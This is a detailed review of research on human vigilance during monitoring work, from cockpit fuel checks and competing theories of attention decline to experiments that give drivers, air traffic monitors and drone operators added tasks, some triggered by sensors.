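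| Dropping it | The pilot stops at any step and starts again at the next waypoint | The pilot ignores the question and it disappears |
| If missed | The other pilot asks about it once | A second question appears, then a chime sounds |
| Known purpose | To compare the flight with the plan and keep the pilots involved | To keep the pilots awake |

Wiener and Curry used a fuel calculation to show that monitoring an aircraft involves thinking as well as looking. In their example, an aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour is 100 miles from its destination and burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons to get there but has only 40. Neither the fuel gauge nor the distance is alarming by itself, so the pilot has to combine them to see the problem.

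The cruise check works in the same way. Suppose the airliner starts its cruise with 12,600 kg of fuel and should burn 2,400 kg an hour, which would leave 3,000 kg at the end. It needs at least 2,000 kg at that point for the descent, the landing and a reserve. At each check, the pilot first writes down how much fuel should remain, and only then reads the gauge:

| Time into cruise | Planned fuel | Actual fuel | Shortfall |
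|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 11,400 kg | 11,400 kg | 0 |
| 1:00 | 10,200 kg | 10,000 kg | 200 kg |
| 1:30 | 9,000 kg | 8,600 kg | 400 kg |

The aircraft is on course and on time, so a headwind does not explain the fuel shortfall. A pilot who simply logs 8,600 kg has reached at most the first of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness, perceiving the fuel level. A pilot who notices the growing shortfall has reached the second level and understands that the aircraft is using more fuel than planned. The third level, projection, means working out how much fuel will be left. At the planned rate, the remaining two and a half hours would use 6,000 kg and leave 2,600 kg, which is enough. But the aircraft has been losing 2,800 kg an hour since the first check. At that rate it will lose another 7,000 kg and finish the cruise with 1,600 kg, so the crew should look for a leak and consider landing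 early.

A good answer to the fuel check is therefore evidence that the pilot knows where the aircraft is, how much fuel it has and what will happen if nothing changes. The evidence is weaker if the pilot can copy the computer's forecast. Copying the computer's position is also a weak check, because the computer may be wrong. Wiener and Curry describe a crew who entered their starting latitude as north instead of south, and neither they nor the navigation system detected the error until after take-off. Comparing the position with a separate source, such as a radio beacon, would make the check more useful.

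A correct answer to the trivia question shows that the pilot is awake and able to read and respond. A slow answer might indicate drowsiness, and a wrong one probably means the pilot doesn't know the river. None of this is evidence about the fuel, the position or any other part of the flight. The question may still rouse a sleepy pilot, perhaps better than a routine sum would.

The fuel check also has large gaps. It covers only one subject, and it doesn't show whether the pilot is watching the instruments between waypoints. Wiener and Curry mention a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the plane went into a steep spiral before the crew acted. It lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. A crew could answer the fuel check correctly and still enter a similar spiral well before the next check.

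## How an extra task can help or harm attention

A fuel check every half hour will help a pilot notice a steep spiral between checks only if the check leaves the pilot more attentive afterwards. An extra task should help if attention fades because watching is too dull, but it may make attention worse if the cause is that watching is already hard mental work.

### When watching is too dull

The traditional explanation for lapses in attention is low arousal. With little to see or do, people become sluggish and then sleepy. If that is the whole problem, almost any stimulating task should help, even one unrelated to the watch, and the benefit should wear off as the person settles down again.

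People who are wide awake can also stop thinking about what they are doing. *The absent mind* (Manly, Robertson and colleagues, 1999) describes a Brighton defender in the 1983 FA Cup final who let an opponent past him to score, then raised his arms to celebrate with the other team. On this account, learned responses compete for control of behaviour, and events that call for a response strengthen it. In a quiet watch such events are rare, so the right response weakens, and a habit or a daydream can take over unless the person makes an effort to keep the task in mind. Psychologists call this mindlessness. An inserted task should counteract it by making the operator think, but pressing the same button every few minutes would soon become automatic too.

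A closely related explanation is mind wandering, in which attention turns to private thoughts. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2024) reports this association in two studies with 730 people, although tiredness could cause both. An extra task might keep the mind from wandering, but a pilot absorbed in a quiz would also be distracted from the aircraft.

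Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. If so, even a motivated driver whose car does most of the driving would have less attention to give when the automation fails. Steady extra work should keep capacity up, but a twenty-second question every ten minutes probably wouldn't, because it raises demand so briefly.

Manly and colleagues tested the mindlessness account with a task that reverses the usual watch. Digits appeared on a screen about once a second, and people pressed a key for every digit except 3. People can easily start tapping without thinking and press by mistake when a 3 appears. In one experiment, 15 people did the task with 3s making up 11%, 22% or 50% of the digits. They wrongly pressed for an average of 16.7, 12.9 and 6.6 of the 50 scored 3s, respectively. Short rests mattered much less. People made 19.0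 errors in unbroken runs of 225 digits and 16.7 when they could pause after every 45. This difference was not statistically significant, but 15 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Another of their experiments compared seven people who reported many everyday lapses of attention with seven who reported few. When 3s were rare, the absent-minded group averaged 9.4 errors out of 30 and the others 3.7. When half the digits were 3s, both groups averaged less than one error. This suggests that frequent targets help people stay attentive, which supports adding planted items to a watch. But people also pressed 40 to 47 milliseconds more slowly when 3s were common, so some of the improvement may have come from caution.

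### When watching is hard work

Watching a display takes effort because the observer has to keep comparing what appears with a remembered standard and deciding whether it matters. Overload theorists argue that this uses up limited mental resources faster than they can recover. If they are right, an extra task should worsen the decline in attention, and only rest should reverse it.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, reasoned that people working mindlessly should find the work undemanding. They had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. A picture of three dots appeared every three seconds, and in one picture in twenty an outer dot was half a centimetre too far from the middle, which meant a damaged part. Half the students pressed a key only for damaged parts, while the other half pressed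 it only for good parts, as in Manly's task.

Detection declined in both groups, but more steeply among the students who pressed only for damaged parts. Both groups rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of the scale and far above the ratings from people who had sorted playing cards. They also reported more worry and distress, and less engagement, than the card sorters.

These ratings are good evidence that watching takes effort, but weaker evidence that the effort causes the decline, since forcing oneself to attend to something dull may also feel like hard work. The card sorters worked for only four minutes, so the length of the watch may explain some of the difference in stress.

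If watching does deplete resources, the kind of extra task should matter. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed multiple resource theory, in which people draw on several pools of mental resources. Two tasks compete more when they use the same sense, the same kind of thinking (verbal or spatial) or the same kind of response. A pilot watching a map display uses vision and spatial judgement. Answering a spoken question about the river in Budapest uses hearing, verbal memory and speech, so it should interfere less than answering the same question on a tablet. A spoken question about where another aircraft will be in five minutes should interfere more, because it requires the same spatial reasoning as the map. Wickens also thought that the total amount of work matters, so even the Budapest question interferes to some extent.

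Several researchers have tested the effect of an extra task by giving people something to remember during a watch. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) describes a 2004 experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman in which performance on a visual-spatial watch declined when people also had a spatial memory task, but not when they had a verbal one. In Helton and Russell's own experiments, published in 2011 and 2013, both kinds of memory load made the decline steeper, and a spatial load interfered further with a spatial watch. Choosing a verbal task for a spatial watch may therefore reduce the harm but not remove it.

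The evidence on memory load is mixed. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which memory load had no effect on the vigilance decrement, even when the load was of the same type as the watch task. It also cites an experiment by the same researchers in which performance declined under light and heavy loads but not under an intermediate one. That would mean an extra task can help up to a point, but other experiments have not always reproduced the result.

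### Leaving the watch and coming back

A memory task runs alongside the watch, but in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011), Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras had people briefly leave the watch and return to it. They proposed that people lose focus through goal habituation. People stop noticing the feel of their clothes because the sensation doesn't change, and Lleras thought that a goal held constantly in mind might fade too. Briefly dropping the goal and taking it up again should renew it.

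The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes an experiment in which 84 people, split into four groups, did a repetitive 50-minute visual task. One group did only the task. Two groups first memorised four digits and agreed to respond if any of them appeared, but only one of these, the "switch" group, saw the digits, twice. The last group saw the digits and ignored them. Performance held steady in the switch group and fell in the other three. Neither memorising the digits nor seeing them can explain the benefit on its own, because the groups that did only one of these also declined.

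This is striking support for inserted tasks, because two responses that took seconds and were unrelated to the watch apparently removed the decrement. Others have had trouble reproducing the benefit. In *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, Helton and Russell (2012) found substantial statistical evidence that such breaks and cues had no effect. Their laboratory later found that switching goals did not slow the decline, and that a first rest break reversed it but a second did not.

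Helton and Russell (2015) compared rest with other interruptions. Students watched a small oval flash either 20 or 25 millimetres from the centre of a screen, and pressed a key only when it appeared at the farther position. After a few minutes, a control group carried on watching while the other groups stopped for 1.76 minutes, each doing something different, and then resumed. The second of the two experiments had 521 students in five groups. The table shows how each group changed from just before the interruption to just after it. Sensitivity is measured as A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

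| During the interruption | Change in sensitivity | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, with a countdown | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Matched letters from memory | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watched for a rare letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Matched dot positions from memory | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Carried on watching | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Sensitivity rose significantly in the rest group, fell significantly in the uninterrupted group, and did not change significantly in the other three. Resource theory predicted that rest would be best, followed by the letter-memory task, then the two tasks that share something with the watch, in either order, and finally continuing without interruption. Two of the 120 possible orders of the five groups fit this prediction, so Helton and Russell put the odds of a match by chance at 1.7%.

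Those odds make the test look more decisive than it was, because underload theorists would also expect the uninterrupted group to do worst. With that group fixed in last place, two of the remaining 24 orders fit, or one in twelve. It is harder to explain with underload theories why the rest group did best, since watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory task.

In the other experiment, with 266 students, changing tasks was less effective than resting. Sensitivity fell by 0.024 among students who switched to the letter watch and by 0.025 among those who carried on, but rose by 0.016 among those who rested. The sessions in both experiments lasted only minutes. In practice, someone else would have to watch the process while an operator rested. The countdown may also matter, since Helton and Russell suggest that people who don't know when a break will end have to stay alert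 for its end, as they would in a vigilance task.

### Running out of attention or spending it elsewhere

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, combined ideas from both camps. They argued that a person has the same amount of attention throughout a watch. The mind naturally drifts towards private thoughts, and keeping it on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking. That control weakens with time, so more attention goes to mind wandering. Performance suffers only when the watch gets less attention than it needs, which is why people can daydream through an easy task without making mistakes.

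Suppose a person has 100 units of attention and a monitoring task needs 60 (the figures are invented). If monitoring depletes resources, the supply might fall to 50 after an hour. On the resource-control account, the supply is still 100, but mind wandering has grown from 10 units to 50. Either way, the task gets only 50 of the 60 units it needs, so performance drops. A person with depleted resources needs rest, but one who has only lost control of them could recover at once if something brought their attention back.

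Adding a memory task that takes 25 units does no harm early in the watch, since 10 units of mind wandering and 25 of memory work leave 65 for the watch. After an hour, the memory task helps only if it reduces mind wandering by more than the 25 units it uses. If it reduces mind wandering by exactly 25, the watch still gets 50, and if it doesn't reduce it at all, the watch gets 25. A task about the process itself, such as the fuel check, avoids much of this loss because attention to the task is partly attention to the process.

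The evidence that control weakens is suggestive. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) found in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* that vigilance and executive control declined together, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small and mention another study in which control did not decline. In the related opportunity-cost model, attention can decline without control wearing out, because people continually weigh the value of attending to the task against the value of thinking about other things, and gradually give the task less attention.

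Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tried to separate depletion from these theories of how people divide their attention. Students pressed a key when a 0 flashed among normal and backward Ds. After every 90 characters, all the students had a ten-second pause, and half of them also saw their accuracy score for those characters. If resources were running out, the score might make people try harder throughout, but it should not stop the decline, because both groups had the same rest. If people were letting their attention go elsewhere, the score could bring it back to the task.

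In the first experiment, with 595 students over nine minutes, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations among students who saw no scores and hardly changed among those who did. Some of that difference came from an early improvement in the group that saw scores. In the second, with 99 students over 18 minutes, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without scores and 0.40 with them. These results are evidence against simple depletion. But showing scores had no effect in a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university. An unplanned analysis by Robison and colleagues suggested that feedback mainly helps people who score lower on reasoning tests, perhaps because the others already keep track of how well they are doing. An inserted task that shows operators how they are performing may therefore help some of them more than one that only interrupts the watch.

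Breaks may also preserve performance without bringing the mind back to the task. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025) gave 45 students a half-hour version of Manly's digit task. Halfway through, some watched a landscape film for three minutes, some did a Stroop task, a standard test that requires ignoring the meaning of colour words, and some carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on. The Stroop group held up significantly better than they did, but the film group's advantage was not significant. Yet all three groups reported more mind wandering as time passed, in response to on-screen questions about whether they were on task.

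Chen and colleagues expected less mind wandering after either break, based on underload theories, and worse performance after the Stroop task, based on overload theories, but found neither. In a statistical model of the students' decisions, the film appeared to preserve their ability to recognise when to hold back. The Stroop group appeared to lose some of that ability but stayed accurate by becoming more cautious. If so, an inserted task can improve operators' results by making them more careful, even though their attention continues to drift. The groups had only 13 to 17 people each, and some of the comparisons behind this interpretation were marginal.

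Real monitoring may involve several of these processes at once. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets while doing a simulated driving task for about 12 minutes. They expected overload to show when targets came quickly, underload when they came slowly, and opportunity costs when one task improved as the other got worse. Different measures declined at different times, and they concluded that all three explanations are partly true. Everyone practised the detection task alone first, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the driving task helped or harmed detection.

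### What each theory predicts for four kinds of task

The table applies the theories to a spoken question lasting a few seconds, a memory task that lasts the whole watch, a visual task about the process (such as the fuel check), and a rest break while someone else watches. Most entries are inferences, because the theorists seldom discussed giving operators extra tasks.

Wiener and Curry recommended extra duties related to the primary task, but multiple resource theory implies that such duties, when visual, compete with monitoring for the same resources. The laboratory studies above don't resolve this disagreement, because their extra tasks gave people no information about what they were watching. These studies also used dots, letters and digits, whereas Mishler and Chen tested secondary tasks on people supervising a partly automated car.

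| Theory | Brief spoken task | Continuous memory task | Visual task related to the watch | Rest break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | Helps for a while, whatever the subject | Helps if it is stimulating | Helps, but no more than any equally stimulating task | Helps little if the rest is quiet |
| Mindlessness and mind wandering | Helps if it requires thought, less once it becomes routine | Relieves monotony but directs thought elsewhere | Helps most, by making the operator think about the process | Helps by breaking the routine |
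| Shrinking capacity (Young and Stanton) | Helps little, because demand rises only briefly | Helps keep capacity up, unless it is too hard | Helps if it comes often enough | Does not help, because demand falls further |
| Depletion, with multiple resources | Costs a little while it lasts | Harms, especially if it is spatial and the watch is too | Harms, by using the same resources as the watch | Helps most |
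| Goal habituation | Helps, because the operator leaves the watch and returns | Does not help, because the operator never leaves the watch | Helps little if it feels like part of the watch | Helps, even if very short |
| Resource control | Helps if it brings attention back to the watch | Harms unless it displaces more mind wandering than the attention it uses | Helps if it keeps attention on the process | Helps if it restores control |

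## Experiments that added tasks to monitoring work

A driver whose car steers itself and controls its own speed still has to watch the road for anything the car can't handle. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested whether occasional spoken questions would help such drivers keep watching. Their 117 participants each watched a 45-minute video of a drive in which 1,350 oncoming cars appeared, about one every two seconds, and 68 of them crossed the centre line. Participants could not steer or brake, but had to press the space bar within five seconds whenever a car crossed the line.

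A control group had no added task. Two other groups answered eight recorded yes-or-no questions at unpredictable times. One group heard general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other heard questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles an hour, and had to look for the answer on the right-hand side of the road.

Underload theories predicted that both sets of questions would help, and overload theories that both would do harm, with the road questions having the larger effect either way. The results matched neither prediction:

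| Questions | Hazards detected | Average missed, out of 68 | Sensitivity (A′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 97.97% | 1.4 | 0.987 |
| About the road | 94.54% | 3.7 | 0.978 |
| None | 94.53% | 3.7 | 0.978 |

With the general-knowledge questions, the average driver missed about two fewer hazards in 45 minutes. Most of the benefit came in the second half of the drive. All three groups detected fewer hazards in the second quarter than in the first, but only the two groups without the questions got worse again in the third. The groups did not differ significantly in how hard they rated the work or in response time, which rose on average from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive.

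It is less clear what the questions changed. People who heard general-knowledge questions were better at telling hazards from normal cars, but also less reluctant to press the key. Mishler and Chen advise caution about both measures, because participants raised so few false alarms that the calculations rest on very little data.

Mishler and Chen suggest that the road questions were stimulating but also competed with monitoring for the use of drivers' eyes, so the benefit and the interference cancelled out. But they never asked a question while a car was crossing the line, so looking at a road sign to answer one can't have directly caused a miss. The interference must have continued after the question, perhaps because drivers who expected to be asked about signs kept glancing to the right between questions. This timing also makes the result for general-knowledge questions a best case, since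 on a real road a question could come just as a hazard appears.

The failure of the road questions does not necessarily contradict Wiener and Curry's advice that added duties should relate to the primary task, because the questions were only about driving in general. Asking about the speed limit, for example, did not help people judge whether an oncoming car would cross the line, which was the one thing they had to watch for. By contrast, a cruising pilot's fuel check makes the pilot examine the readings that would reveal a leak.

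### Clicking on aircraft

An added task can be much more closely related to the monitoring itself. Mishler and Chen cite an experiment by Pop and colleagues (2012) in which people monitoring air traffic clicked on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. Sixteen students first trained for six weeks on a simulator of a future American air traffic system, in which automation keeps the aircraft separated and the controller watches for failures in the automation. The students then spent four weeks on monitoring sessions, some more engaging than others.

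The students' performance declined during the sessions, except in the engaging condition after extended practice. Mishler and Chen cite this as a case of clicking cancelling the vigilance decrement, but they don't mention the practice. The result is surprising because one would expect clicking to help most when it is new and less as it becomes automatic. Perhaps clicking took up attention until the students had mastered it. Most experiments on inserted tasks test beginners for an hour or two, so they could miss a benefit that takes weeks to appear or one that fades.

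*Vigilance in a dynamic environment* (2016) reports four more experiments in which people looked for failures of air traffic automation. The researchers varied how often failures occurred, how much training people had, how much they had to keep in mind and whether they had a second task. In the pooled results, complex instructions about the monitoring task reliably made performance decline over time, but other kinds of mental load did not. This is consistent with the results for the two kinds of question in the car, where extra mental work also did more harm when it was related to the monitoring. It also suggests that designers should not assume an added task is safe just because it is relevant.

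### Talking to drivers on empty roads

Driving by hand on an empty road resembles monitoring in that little happens for long periods, and researchers have tried added tasks there since at least the 1980s. Drory (1985) had people drive a simulated truck for seven hours. Those who had to report the odometer reading aloud every 15 minutes drove better than those who did not. Gershon and colleagues (2009) gave drivers multiple-choice general-knowledge questions on long, monotonous drives. The drivers kept their lane better, and their heartbeat became more regular, which researchers often treat as a sign of mental effort.

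Atchley, Chan and Gregersen, in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, studied when to give drivers an added task. In an earlier study with a drive of about 25 minutes, Atchley and Chan had found that talking helped when it began near the end but not when it continued throughout. The new study used a drive of about 90 minutes on a straight, flat, nearly empty motorway. In the talking task, drivers heard a word and replied with the first word that came to mind. A new word followed after four seconds, whether or not they had answered.

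The researchers divided the drive into nine blocks of about ten minutes. One group talked only in the last block. A second talked throughout the first block and then for two minutes in each later one. A third listened to a radio show, and a fourth just drove. The main measure was how much the car wandered within its lane, calculated as the standard deviation of its position. Afterwards, drivers tried to recall the fast-food billboards they had passed, which nobody had told them to remember.

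| Group | Wandering in the last block | Billboards recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Talked only at the end | 0.38 m | 64% |
| Listened to the radio | 0.46 m | 49% |
| Talked on and off throughout | 0.49 m | 34% |
| Just drove | 0.55 m | 64% |

The drivers who began talking in the last block had wandered by 0.51 metres in the previous block, so the improvement was sudden and large. The researchers also used an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical signals through the scalp, to calculate the ratio of slow-wave to fast-wave strength. A lower ratio indicates greater alertness. The ratio fell from 4.25 to 3.24 when these drivers started talking, and it did not change significantly in any other group.

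Atchley and colleagues conclude that the timing made the difference. But the second group talked for only two minutes of the last block, while the first apparently talked for all of it, so the groups differed in how much they were talking as well as in when they had started. Each group also had only ten drivers, after the researchers had to discard data from 29 of the 69 participants because of equipment failure and movement that spoiled the recordings.

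Drivers who talked only at the end remembered as many billboards as those who never talked, but they had passed most of the billboards before they began talking, so their recall is weak evidence that late talking does no harm. The poor recall of drivers who talked on and off is a better guide to how talking affects a driver's awareness of the roadside.

Steady lane keeping is also an ambiguous sign of alertness, because a distracted driver may make fewer small steering corrections, which keeps the car steadier on a straight road. Atchley and colleagues accept that this could explain why the second group kept its lane well at the start of the drive. They think the improvement late in the drive reflected real alertness, partly because the EEG results were consistent with this and partly because a sudden stop sign had the same effect on drivers' steering as talking did.

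In an earlier, less optimistic thesis, *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task*, Chan (2008) gave people a second task during two laboratory vigilance tasks and a simulated drive. In the laboratory, people who had the second task throughout improved as the session went on, but only to about the level of someone whose vigilance was already low. On the drive, the second task seemed to help people drive more steadily in the later stages, but they remembered less of what they had passed. Chan concluded that the benefit might not outweigh the drawbacks.

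These driving studies do not show how long the benefit lasts. The late talkers talked until the drive ended, so nobody knows whether they would have stayed alert for another half hour. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, by contrast, every hazard appeared between questions, so any benefit had to last after the question ended.

### Waiting until attention fades

If an added task works best when people are least alert, a fixed schedule will often start it at the wrong time. A machine could instead monitor the operator and start a task when attention drops. *A real-time closed-loop system for predicting and counteracting lapses of attention* (Risser, St. John and Kobus, 2008) describes a three-year project for the US Army that built and tested such a system.

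The project's system first used sensors to measure the operator's alertness. It measured how far apart the eyelids were and how much the head nodded without touching the operator, and a wireless EEG headset provided two more measures.

Software then combines the readings into an inattention score. In the first year, the researchers tested how well the four measures together predicted the share of targets a person missed in each five-minute block of a watch. No single measure accounted for more than 13% of the variation in misses, but the four together accounted for 42%. When the researchers fitted the formula to each person separately, the figure ranged from 32% to 91%. These individual figures overstate how well the measures predict misses, because each person supplied only ten blocks. Four measures unrelated to attention would still account for about 44% of the variation among ten numbers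 on average, because a formula with four adjustable weights can partly fit so few points by chance.

The system then compares the score with a threshold. A low threshold will make it interrupt people who are paying attention, while a high one will make it miss real lapses. The choice is harder when lapses are uncommon. Suppose the software checks a pilot once a minute for four hours, the pilot is inattentive in 24 of the 240 minutes, and the software is right 76% of the time whether or not the pilot is attentive. It will start about 18 tasks in inattentive minutes and about 52 in attentive ones, so nearly three in four tasks will interrupt a pilot who was paying attention.

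In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded the EEG of 29 people who either worked on a set of computer tasks or only monitored automation doing them. The recordings let the researchers tell active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy. A system that had to detect lapses during a watch might be less accurate, since that is probably harder than telling two kinds of work apart. The experiment did add some support for using EEG this way, because one EEG measure predicted people's situational awareness even after allowing for their workload and performance, whereas a measure of blood oxygen in the brain did not. Awareness scores during monitoring were about half those during active work.

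When the score crosses the threshold, the task begins. The operator has to respond to it, which is meant to rouse them, and then returns to monitoring. The sensors keep running, so another lapse can trigger another task. Engineers call this a closed loop because the operator's state controls the task, which in turn changes that state. In Europe, the MINIMA Consortium's *Concept Description* (2017) set out plans for a similar "vigilance and attention controller" for people supervising highly automated aircraft arrivals.

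### Testing the triggers

Risser and colleagues tested the tasks before they had a working loop. People did a 45-minute watch twice, once with nothing added and once with one of three interruptions. One was a ring tone. In the other two, a voice read out three or four digits and the person had to reorder them. The software started an interruption whenever someone missed a target, as a stand-in for the sensors.

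All three interruptions cut misses by about 30%. The digit tasks worked no better than the ring tone, although people found the ring tone more frustrating and less appropriate. The digit tasks also made people worse at detecting targets that appeared during those tasks. People whose performance had declined most without interruptions gained most from them. Some of that gain would occur in any repeated test, because someone who has an unusually bad session tends to do better in another.

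Interrupting people after every miss also gives them feedback on their performance, if they notice the connection. Robison and colleagues found that periodic scores alone can slow the decline, at least in some groups. Feedback could therefore explain part of the 30%, and it would help explain why a ring tone alone did as well as a mental task. A real monitoring system could not give this feedback without detecting the missed fault, in which case it could report the fault itself.

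In the third year, the team tested the complete loop on 18 people in a 40-minute watch, and St. John and Risser published the results in 2009. The system gave people a demanding mental task either when the sensors detected inattention or at random times. Misses increased over the session in both conditions, but people missed 17% fewer targets overall when the task was timed to detected inattention.

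This is good evidence that the sensors detected something useful. It doesn't show that triggered tasks are better than no tasks, because nobody did the watch without added tasks. Suppose people missed 100 targets with random tasks and 83 with triggered ones. If they would have missed 110 with no tasks, both kinds helped, but if they would have missed 80, both did harm and using the sensors only reduced the harm.

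### Adding a condition with no tasks

For *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, French, Carretta and Flach (2011) recruited 16 military and civilian employees of an air base in Ohio. Each did one 45-minute watch with nothing added and another with either an alarm or a mental task. The researchers presented the tasks at partly random times because they hoped operators could benefit without wearing sensors.

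French and colleagues also made the monitoring task more realistic. In the earlier experiments with the ring tone and digits, an icon appeared every two seconds in one of six places, and people looked for a truck that was slightly larger than the others. French and colleagues instead showed people simulated video of ordinary city life at two street junctions and asked them to spot any of 11 suspicious behaviours, which could occur anywhere.

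Detection dropped after the first 15 minutes and then partly recovered. The added tasks made no significant difference to hits or false alarms. People rated their workload at about 34 out of 100 without the tasks and 32 with them. They had rated a short letter-detection test before the watch at 62.5, so they evidently found the video undemanding. According to the underload theories, an added task should improve performance on such a watch.

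French and colleagues suspected that the schedule explained the lack of effect, and suggested that operators may need sensors to benefit from such a task. Carretta and French (2012), in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, tried again with a mental task on a schedule like the one the sensors had produced. Performance declined during the watch, and the task again had no effect. Carretta and French thought this cast doubt on whether such tasks would help in real work, especially without sensors.

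Neither experiment tested the sensors, so neither can show that triggering is necessary. The first also had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. A suspicious event occurred about once every two and a half minutes, or 18 times per session. If someone would normally miss five, a 30% reduction would prevent one or two misses. People looking for trucks had about 135 targets in the same time, so the same proportional benefit would be much easier to see.

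In *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, Aghaei, Burns and Morita (2011) tested whether stimulation is enough to keep people attentive when they don't have to respond to it. The 98 participants watched or listened for changes in how long a signal lasted. Some felt frequent vibrations from a belt, some felt occasional ones, some had a rest break instead, and some had neither. Performance declined over time in every group. The rest break helped, but the vibrations had no significant benefit at either rate.

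This contrasts with the success of the ring tone, which did not seem to require a response either. But the vibrations did not depend on whether someone had just missed a signal, which is another reason to suspect that the ring tone worked partly by giving feedback. The belt's vibrations may also have been too weak, and Aghaei and colleagues suggested trying stronger ones. With two kinds of watch and four conditions, they had only about 12 people in each combination.

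### Steering a drone's camera for four hours

Few experiments last as long as a real shift. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had 22 US Army soldiers, who were not drone operators by trade, do a four-hour simulated drone mission on each of two days. The soldiers watched a map and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. They saw four events a minute for two hours and 19 a minute for the other two.

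On the first day nobody had an added task. At the slow pace, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15, then to roughly 80%, where it stayed. At the fast pace, accuracy averaged about 91% and did not decline significantly. This supports the idea that too little work caused the decline. Response times are harder to interpret, because Kelley and colleagues contradict themselves about which pace produced faster responses.

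On the second day, the researchers divided the soldiers into three groups. One group also had to steer the drone's camera continuously to keep it on a target. Another wore a visor that shone bright blue-green light into their eyes for five minutes before each half of the mission. The third was a control group. Accuracy at the slow pace seemed to change differently over time in the three groups. It fell steadily in the control group. It also fell steadily among the soldiers steering the camera, but improved in the last 15 minutes. In the visor group, it fell for an hour and then recovered. But when the researchers compared individual periods, using a stricter threshold for significance to allow for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences. They concluded that there was insufficient evidence for either remedy.

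Delays during the COVID-19 pandemic had cut the study short, and technical errors spoiled the second-day data of two soldiers. That left one group of ten and two groups of five. With groups this small, a simple comparison of two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.7 to 2 standard deviations. The benefit of general-knowledge questions in Mishler and Chen's experiment works out to roughly 0.7 standard deviations. A study the size of the Army's would miss a benefit that large about four times in five.

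Steering the camera was a continuous visual and spatial task, so multiple resource theory suggests it should have interfered with watching a map. Kelley and colleagues found no clear sign that it did, but they could have missed moderate harm as easily as a moderate benefit.

### Why the results conflict

The table covers the experiments with the most detailed results. Most compared a watch that included the added task with an otherwise similar watch, but the comparison watch sometimes included some added task too.

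| Experiment | Added task | Timing | People | No-task control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishler and Chen | General-knowledge questions | Eight at random, never during a hazard | 117 in three groups, including the group below | Yes | More hazards detected, but no faster |
| Mishler and Chen | Questions about the road | As above | As above | Yes | No difference |
| Pop and colleagues | Clicking on aircraft | As each aircraft arrived | 16 trained students | Less engaging condition | No decline, but only after long practice |
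| Atchley and colleagues | Word association | Last ten minutes of 90 | 40 in four groups, including the group below | Yes | Steadier driving, more alert EEG |
| Atchley and colleagues | Word association | On and off throughout | As above | Yes | No benefit late in the drive, fewer billboards recalled |
| Risser and colleagues, second year | Ring tone or reordering digits | After each miss | Same people with and without the task | Yes | About 30% fewer misses |
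| Risser and colleagues, third year | Demanding mental task | When sensors detected inattention | 18 | No, random tasks instead | 17% fewer misses |
| French and colleagues | Alarm or mental task | Partly random | 16 | Yes | No significant effect |
| Carretta and French | Mental task | Schedule resembling the sensors' | Not comparable | Yes | No effect |
| Aghaei and colleagues | Vibrating belt, no response | Occasional or frequent | 98 in eight groups | Yes | No significant benefit |
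| Kelley and colleagues | Steering a camera | Continuous | 20 in three groups | Yes | Inconclusive |

Mishler and Chen noticed that the tasks that helped in earlier studies were mostly brief and occasional and did not overlap with the watch, while those that did harm tended to be continuous, load memory and compete with the watch. Their own result for general knowledge fits this pattern, as does the low billboard recall of drivers who kept having to talk. But the Air Force tasks were also intermittent, and they had no measurable effect. Being brief and occasional may be necessary for an added task to help, but it does not seem to be sufficient.

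The Air Force researchers preferred timing as the explanation, and some evidence supports it. The late talkers improved when they were least alert, and tasks timed by the sensors worked better than tasks timed at random. But Mishler and Chen found a benefit with random questions and no sensors. Carretta and French copied the sensors' schedule and found no benefit, although a copied schedule provides the right number of tasks, not necessarily when a particular person's attention lapses.

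The kind of monitoring task may matter more. Mishler and Chen, like Risser and colleagues, used a steady stream of similar items in which people looked for one simple difference. This is close to the classic laboratory task, in which attention reliably declines. The video of street junctions had many kinds of target, which typically stayed in view for 11 seconds, so someone whose attention drifted for five seconds could still catch one. An interruption that briefly restores attention helps less when short lapses do so little harm.

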